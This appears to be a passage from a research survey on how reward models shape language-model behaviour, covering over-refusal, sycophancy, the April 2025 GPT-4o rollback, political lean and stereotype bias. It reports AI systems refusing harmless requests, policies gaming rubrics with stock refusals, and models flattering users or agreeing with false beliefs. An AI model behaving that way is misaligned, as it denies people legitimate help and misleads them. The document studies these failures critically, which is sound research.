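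When Kim and Kumar applied the combined reward to the reasoning and the answer together, the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part avoided this. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they tested. The drawback is that the model writes harmful reasoning by design, which could be a risk if users can read it.

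Agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser, can be unhelpful even when they don't refuse. *RUBAS* (2026) proposes a rubric-based reward for agent safety and compares it with a simpler rule-based one. Under the simpler reward, an agent must use a tool to earn any reward on a harmless task. On a harmful task, it must refuse and use no tools. On sensitive tasks, it can use only tools from a safe list. These rules discourage over-refusal, but they would also penalise an agent that correctly completes a harmless task without a tool.

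Policies can also exploit rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls it "criterion bleeding" when a policy satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by repeating stock refusals to score well on safety. One remedy it describes is Safe RLHF, which trains separate models for helpfulness and harm and maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

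### How reward models score five ways of responding

Refusing and complying are the two ends of a range. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five styles of response: a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without details the user could act on) and full compliance. In the study, 480 people in the United States used a seven-point scale to rate responses to neutrally worded questions. Each was told to imagine an innocent motive for some questions and a malicious one for others. The table shows approximate average ratings, calculated from the study's regression results.

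| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Participants liked full compliance best, and the motive they had been given made almost no difference. Among the other four styles, all of which Zheng and colleagues count as refusals, they clearly preferred partial compliance. But these ratings measure users' satisfaction, not the risk to others. The researchers had also screened out harmful content, so even the fully compliant answers were safe to show. People might rate a full answer to a dangerous question differently.

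Zheng and colleagues then used five public reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, to score the same five styles. They used the 45 harmless-sounding questions in their own dataset and 440 harmful-sounding ones from the CASE-Bench dataset. Each question appeared with no stated motive, with an innocent motive and with a malicious one.

For the harmless-sounding questions, most reward models ranked compliance above refusal when the motive was innocent and below it when the motive was malicious. Their rankings differed more for the harmful-sounding questions. Two models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model, ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower.

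The base model can't fully explain this split. A Skywork reward model also built on Gemma 2 27B didn't share QRM-Gemma's preference for full compliance, and neither did a Llama-based reward model from QRM-Gemma's developer. Zheng and colleagues infer that training on different reward models could lead to different safety behaviour, but they didn't train any policies to test this.

The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the kinds of refusal on both sets of questions, even though participants liked it most. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the nine chatbots they tested seldom used it. That is plausible, but they don't show that any of those chatbots was trained with these reward models.

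The low scores may also have been justified. The study defines partial compliance as an answer that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no indication that anything has been withheld. A reward model that favors honesty or completeness should give such an answer a low score. An answer that gave the same general information and openly declined to give the rest might have scored better, and it would be closer to what OpenAI's newer reward encourages.

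### Opposite tendencies behind the same safety average

Developers usually see a single safety score for each reward model. In the original RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues calculated this score from five groups of prompts. Four test whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and the fifth, from XSTest, tests whether it prefers a helpful answer to a needless refusal. The table shows two pairs of reward models with similar averages.

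| Reward model | Published safety average | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest, should refuse | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 66.1 | 76.0 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 58.1 | 16.8 |
| Matter-0.1-7B-boost | 66.3 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 96.8 |
| Beaver-7B cost model | 81.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 76.5 | 35.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.2 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 94.8 |

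The Qwen and Matter models differ by only 0.2 points on average, but the Qwen model scored a refusal higher than an answer on about 83% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 3% for the Matter model. On the XSTest requests that should be refused, the Matter model scored the harmful answer higher 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the Qwen model.

Both are chatbots trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. RewardBench scores them by how much training raised the probability of each answer, which is the implicit reward described earlier for Gemma and Llama. The other two are ordinary trained reward models and show a similar contrast. The Beaver cost model comes from Safe RLHF and scores only harm, so its developers never meant it to be the sole reward. Someone choosing by the safety average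 could still have picked it over Eurus.

Small changes to the preference data can produce such differences. Two versions of another DPO chatbot, Zephyr 7B, differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset. The alpha version preferred refusal on 79% of the XSTest requests that should be refused, and the beta version on 62%. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the data. On harmless questions, the alpha version preferred answering 97% of the time and the beta version 98%.

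The average also depends on the weight given to each group of prompts. According to the paper, a model should answer 250 of the XSTest prompts and refuse 154. But the published averages match the scores in the table only if these two numbers are swapped, which makes over-refusal count for about a fifth of the safety score instead of a third. With the stated numbers, the Qwen model's average falls to 57 and the Beaver model's to about 74, while the Matter model's rises to 71 and Eurus stays at 81.

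## Sycophancy after training and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can recognise a needless refusal as a fault, but they may simply enjoy flattery, and their ratings can then teach a reward model to favour it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect in the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' ratings.

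### Claude 2's reward model, with and without a request for the truth

Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them were sycophantic. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Since the developers of all five had used human feedback, the researchers then examined the feedback.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's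 beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

Anthropic trained the Claude 2 reward model partly on these data, with AI judgements added for harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues used it to score conversations in two ways, once as usual and once with a short exchange added at the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The model's parameters were the same both times, so any difference in the scores came from the added text.

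For each prompt, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers, and the reward model picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 32. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- giving an argument more positive feedback when the user says they like it
- changing a factual answer to fit the user's opinion
- repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

The reward model consistently picked more sycophantic answers without the request for truth than with it. Even without the request, using the reward model to pick the best of N answers from this policy reduced sycophancy in two of the three tests, those for the second and third kinds, compared with taking a random answer.

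During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased feedback more often and repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model had made the poem mistakes less common, so anyone relying on that result would have wrongly expected training to reduce them. The two tests also used different starting policies and prompts, and either difference could explain the reversal. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic didn't train a second Claude 2 with the request for truth added, so the training results don't show how much a less sycophantic reward would have helped.

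### Persuasive answers to 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. The hardest were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. In each test, a user stated one of the misconceptions and asked for a comment.

The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another Anthropic reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples. Crowd-workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ratings from non-experts might not solve the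 problem.

In a final test, the researchers instructed the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and let the reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. For about a quarter of these misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers was truthful, so even an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer would have picked a sycophantic one. For the rest, a truthful answer was available, but the reward model picked one only about a third of the time. Across all the misconceptions, adding the request for truth helped, but the reward model still did much worse than the ideal judge.

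The test set was small, and Claude 2 itself judged which answers were truthful. But the comparison shows that adding a few lines of text to a reward model's input can noticeably change which answers it selects.

### When a reward makes sycophancy more common

Shapira and colleagues worked out in February 2026 when optimising a reward raises sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the base policy's answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The reward tilt is the difference between the two groups' average scores:

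reward tilt = average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers

A positive tilt means that the reward favours agreement. If training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty, the exact effect on a given prompt is

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base policy's agreement rate, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. This condition is the same as a positive tilt when the KL penalty is strong, but not always when it is weak.

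If every agreeing answer scores 1, every correcting answer scores 0, and β = 1, a policy that agreed with the user's mistake 30% of the time before training will do so 54% of the time afterwards. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a reward tilted toward agreement increases agreement with mistakes most on questions where the base policy is already split between agreeing and correcting.

The tilt comes from the preference data. If the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators exactly, the tilt equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. (The log-odds of a probability P is log(P/(1 − P)), which is zero at 50%.) This average can be negative even if annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose that for 80% of the agreeing answers, annotators prefer the answer to a correction 70% of the time, but for the other 20%, perhaps the crudest flattery, they do so only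 2% of the time. They then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.10, so a reward model fitted to their choices would score corrections slightly higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the tilt is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may mistake agreement for accuracy. They didn't test this, but it matters for the GPT-4o case, where users rated answers to their own messages.

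### Similar tilt in three public reward models

To see how common tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges a correct one with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models trained on human preferences then scored all 128.

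The reward favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, despite their different sizes: about 0.4 billion parameters (DeBERTa-v3), 3 billion (OpenLLaMA-3B) and 7 billion (Beaver-7B). Replacing one of these models with another would probably not have solved the problem.

Public reward models vary in how sycophantic they are. The five that Fein and colleagues tested favored answers that agreed with a wrong user between 24% and 63% of the time. Even at 24%, training could reinforce users' mistakes in many cases. The share of tilted prompts doesn't show how large the tilt is, or whether different reward models fail on the same prompts.

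The measurement has other weaknesses. The instruction to agree may have made the answers warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have rewarded that style rather than the agreement. Some prompts also don't contain a false belief, such as one where the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether tilt predicts the effect of best-of-N. They measured the tilt on answers from one language model and sampled new answers from another, a Llama 3 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. As the reward model chose from more samples, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. A public version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of other training choices.

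### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward with a penalty λ on answers that agree with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ, where λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero. In the example above, λ is 1, which cancels the one-point advantage of agreeing answers and keeps the agreement rate at 30%. The paper proves that, among policies that don't increase agreement on the prompt, this correction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The correction should therefore change the rest of what the reward teaches as little as possible.

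The correction stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the base policy already has. It also needs a reliable way to detect whether the user is wrong and whether an answer agrees with them. Fein and colleagues had limited success with the first of these when they tried to use a reward model's activations to separate justified from unjustified agreement. If the detector makes mistakes, a policy can learn to exploit them, for example by implying agreement without stating it.

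Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. They didn't train a model with either kind of penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### The GPT-4o update

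OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model it offered in ChatGPT, on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

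OpenAI explained the incident in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

According to the second post, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour.

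The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first post, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But that post also describes training on thumbs ratings as normal practice, so it's unclear how much of the added signal was new.

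A new signal can have this effect even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a balanced one, and the new thumbs-up/thumbs-down signal scores it two points above. If the weights are 0.7 for the primary reward and 0.3 for the new signal, the flattering answer is 0.1 points behind. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery.

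Several changes can also combine to produce a shift that none would cause alone. If flattery starts one point behind the alternative and three changes each add 0.4 points to its score, no single change puts it ahead, but all three together do. This would fit OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI hasn't published the actual scores or weights in either post.

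### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Not reported |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some felt that it was "slightly" off |
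| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's formal tests measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but the expert testers didn't name it as a problem with this update. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

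OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery in the moment, a model that has learned to flatter them should do well on both the reward signal and the test. A more independent test could have measured whether the advice was sound, or whether users were still satisfied weeks later.

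The incident shows that a model trained with a changed set of rewards could pass the checks OpenAI used at the time and still behave in a way that OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged. It is weaker evidence that the reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

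OpenAI could have separated these causes with an ablation, by training the same model again with one change left out. It says it usually tests changes individually before combining them, so it may already have had some of the models needed for this comparison. But neither post gives a measurement of sycophancy for any of those models, the updated model, or the version it replaced.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

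After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to trying updates early, and announce even minor updates with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

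OpenAI later scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score (lower is better) was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

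These results fit the idea that changing the reward changes how sycophantic a model is. The tests with real users make it unlikely that the improvement was limited to a fixed set of prompts. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new signal. If OpenAI used the same method to score sycophancy in training and in testing, the figures may also overstate the improvement.

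The score didn't cover every way an agreeable chatbot can harm its users. The system card describes emotional dependence as a separate problem that is hard to measure because it seems rare. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and reported that the update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

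A chatbot can also remain sycophantic on some topics even when its average rate of sycophancy is low. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

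## Political lean and social bias in reward scores

A reward model can favour one side of a political argument even when the user has expressed no view, which distinguishes this bias from sycophancy. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that three public reward models gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones. Other researchers have compared reward scores with opinion surveys or tested them for stereotypes. None of these studies trained a policy on the rewards, so all the reward model results below show only how reward models score text.

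### Paired political statements

Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to write TwinViews-13k, a dataset of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In a pair about regulation, for example, the left-leaning statement calls for more rules to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for fewer rules to promote innovation and growth.

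The three reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, were OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-based model, a 3-billion-parameter model built on OpenLLaMA, and the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. All three leaned left, and the larger models leaned further. But they also differ in training data and methods, so size may not be the cause.

Part of the gap could come from tone. In a pair about clean energy, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one criticises subsidies for distorting the market and wasting money. A reward model that favours upbeat text would look left-leaning on this pair. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to match the statements in style and length, but the prompt printed in their appendix contains no such instruction. They checked that the statements had the intended politics and acknowledge that the two sides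 may differ systematically in style.

### Reward models trained only on facts

The left lean might reflect the opinions of the people who labelled the preference data. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models without any such data. They instead trained the models to score the true statement in a pair above the false one, using four datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people into common errors), FEVER (facts from Wikipedia), SciQ (school science) and a set of simple facts written by language models.

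The researchers trained reward models from pretrained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each of four datasets. They trained each of the 12 combinations five times, on different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, the reward models scored left-leaning TwinViews statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

The lean was usually stronger in the larger models. Size wasn't the only difference between the models, though, because the team fine-tuned all the parameters of the smallest but used low-rank adaptation for the other two. The paper also reports the lean in raw reward points, so a model with a wider range of scores would seem to lean more. *Large Means Left* (2025) found a similar effect of size in language models' own answers, which it compared with the positions of German political parties.

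The lean varied a lot by topic. Each figure in the table is the overall effect plus the topic's own effect in the paper's regression. A negative number means the left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Three public reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
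| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

### Why training on facts might produce a left lean

Openly political content in the factual datasets can't be the main cause of the lean, because the lean appeared without it. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches, and removed the political content before training. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. One removed item, from SciQ, named human actions as the main cause of recent global warming.

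The political lean could also come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only single words and phrases of two or three words. On the facts written by language models, it showed a political lean similar to that of the reward models, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs. Simple word patterns are therefore an unlikely explanation for those three, but the test doesn't rule out subtler features of style.

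The facts might also support one side more than the other. Someone who accepts the science of climate change is more likely to agree with left-leaning statements about it, and a reward model could learn this association. This explanation fits the public reward models fairly well, since they leaned furthest left on climate change. It fits the reward models trained on facts poorly, because they leaned only slightly left on climate change and furthest left on labour unions, a topic school science barely covers.

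The lean could also come from pretraining. Training on pairs of factual statements doesn't require a reward model to choose between political opinions, so it may leave the base model's existing associations in place. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit such associations from their base models for words about freedom and love. All of the reward models trained on facts started from Pythia, which was pretrained on a text collection called the Pile. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify a sample of the Pile and found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

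Fulay and colleagues' controls don't test this explanation. A direct test would take base models with different political leans and train a reward model from each on the same facts. Ceron and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared language models' positions on eight policy issues with the positions in the models' training data, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

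Researchers also disagree about whether base models lean left. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models leaned further right than they did after fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already leaned left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models are only mildly left of centre and that their incoherent answers make the measurement noisy.

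Pretraining and later training could both contribute to a reward model's political lean. Ceron and colleagues examined the data from both stages for OLMo 3, an open model from Ai2. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. These ratios don't show what a reward model would learn from the preference data, because that depends on which answer in each pair was preferred.

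### Does alignment imply a left lean?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that developers can't avoid some left lean if they want their models to be harmless and honest. He says harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which reflects ideas about fairness and inclusion that are more central to the left. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, and people who reject that consensus on climate change or vaccines are more often on the far right. He concludes that removing the lean would make a model less harmless or less honest.

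Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence for the claim about honesty, and suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on issues like climate and public health. This explanation poorly fits the reward models trained on facts, as the results by topic showed. Most political disagreements are also partly about what to do, not only what is true. Two people can agree that humans are warming the planet and still disagree about subsidies for clean energy.

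The part of the argument about harmlessness depends on what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a human being, so a commitment to avoiding harm doesn't settle which side a model should take. Hagendorff himself notes that conservatives place more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that the leading developers' guidelines leave these values out. If so, the lean follows from the developers' choice of values, and a developer who chose differently could train a harmless and honest model that leaned less to the left.

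Reward models seem to give some conservative values little weight. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two Skywork reward models and four language models acting as judges on pairs of answers that expressed opposite values from the World Values Survey. When given no information about the user, all six favoured answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. The models differed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

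Hagendorff also says that the lean seems to come from later training and isn't simply absorbed from pretraining data, but Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already have it. He argues more convincingly that any definition of harm will suit some political views better than others, so a developer can't make a reward model neutral just by ignoring politics.

### Whose opinions the scores match

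A left-right scale hides many differences between people. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. The 493 questions came from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and had no correct answers.

For each question q, the reward model scores every possible answer c. A formula then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

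share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / (sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all possible answers c′)

Yang compares these shares with the shares of a group's members who chose each answer. The distance between the two is the average number of steps along the answer scale that opinions would have to move to make them match. For a question with N answers,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the result is averaged over all the questions. Suppose a question has four answers, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a reward model scores them all equally. Its alignment is 1 with a group that is evenly divided among the four answers, but only 0.5 with a group whose members all say "very likely".

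The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 and those who identified with neither major party also ranked well. Certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views on either side ranked worst. The seven reward models largely agreed on this order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was highest for income (0.91) and party (0.83).

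This pattern may be only weak evidence of the reward models' politics. As the four-answer example shows, a reward model with only weak preferences will match divided groups better than groups whose members mostly agree. People with extreme political views probably agree with each other more often than moderates do, so they could rank low for this reason alone.

Yang found larger differences between reward models than between groups of people. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers, overall alignment ranged from 0.73 for Beaver-7B to 0.93 for a Pythia-based model from OpenAssistant. But the formula depends on the range of a model's scores. Two answers that score 1 and 0 get shares of 73% and 27%, while two that score 10 and 0 get shares of almost 100% and almost 0%. Two reward models that rank every answer in the same order can therefore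 get different alignment scores.

Yang puts more weight on the rankings, arguing that reward models with the same ranking would train the same policy. This is true for best-of-N, but not for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters, as in the lock-picking example.

### How much the results depend on wording

Political tests of language models can give very different results if the question changes slightly. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading language models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. When the questions gave no information about who was asking, each model answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of them. That share fell to 14–43% when the question began with "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93%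 with a similar opening from a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models infer who is asking and adapt their answers to that person. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the one favoured by Democrats 75% of the time, even when the person's identity wasn't stated. Part of a chatbot's measured lean may be sycophancy towards the kind of person who gives chatbots political tests. This would also count against Hagendorff's explanation, since a lean that came only from honesty and harmlessness shouldn't reverse when a Republican asks.

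These answers come from trained language models, and reward scores may behave differently. Yang added a description of a person to the survey questions, such as their age, income or political party, to see whether the reward models would move towards the views of that person's group. The effects were small, from 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Most reward models matched the group better without the description. Yang also varied the format of one question and found that the reward models' ranking of its answers was stable, but one question is too few to rule out an effect on the others.

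Ghate and colleagues had more success with newer models. They gave each model a profile of a user's values and preferred writing style and asked it to pick the answer the user would like better. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without the profile to about 75% with it. When the profile contained only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant facts among some 200 statements about the user. The choice of questions raises the scores, because the test includes only those that GPT-4.1 answered correctly when given the relevant preferences.

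When no answer matched both the user's values and preferred style, the models usually chose one that matched the style. The Skywork reward models also adapted better to style than to values. A developer who describes users to the reward model, hoping to serve people with different politics, may therefore mostly change the tone of the answers.

### Stereotypes about gender, race and religion

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy are less prone to stereotypes. They studied five public reward models in detail and ran the same tests on 27 models, including those five.

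The StereoSet test pairs a sentence, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man", with a stereotypical continuation (he came to the country illegally) and a non-stereotypical one (he is a legal citizen). The WinoGender test changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work, such as a technician telling a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. The table shows how often each reward model scored the non-stereotypical continuation higher, and how often it scored "she" above "he". The percentages are converted from the paper's log-odds, and 50% means no preference.

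| Reward model | RewardBench | All stereotypes | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | "She" over "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% | 47% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% | 27% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% | 60% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 65% |

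Skywork-8B favours stereotypes about gender and profession and disfavours those about race and religion. These biases cancel out, so its overall StereoSet score is almost perfectly balanced. Most of the other models show a similar pattern, though the religion results are uncertain because that part of the test has only 78 pairs. In the wider pool, 12 of the 16 models trained specifically as reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly disfavoured them.

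The two tests of gender bias can also give conflicting results. ArmoRM hardly distinguishes between "he" and "she" but favours gender stereotypes more than the other four models do. Similarly, Yang found that UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions about people, yet it consistently favoured stereotypes on StereoSet. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pool, UltraRM chose the stereotype in 68% of StereoSet pairs, more than any other model.

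InternLM2-7B seems to avoid stereotypes best, but it may also favor irrelevant text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also compared each stereotypical continuation with an irrelevant one, such as a sentence about a bruised knee after the one about the professor. The other four reward models chose the relevant sentence 87–95% of the time. InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant one 56% of the time, which suggests that it could pick off-topic answers if a developer used it for best-of-N.

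However, that result depended on the wording of the prompt. With an added instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence only 13% of the time. The instruction also reduced its preference for non-stereotypical continuations from 59% to 45%, so the model no longer stood out from the others. On the pronoun test, an added instruction changed 9–32% of each reward model's choices. Some of that is numerical noise, because processing the same sentences in batches of a different size changed 2–20% of the choices.

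### Does benchmark accuracy predict social bias?

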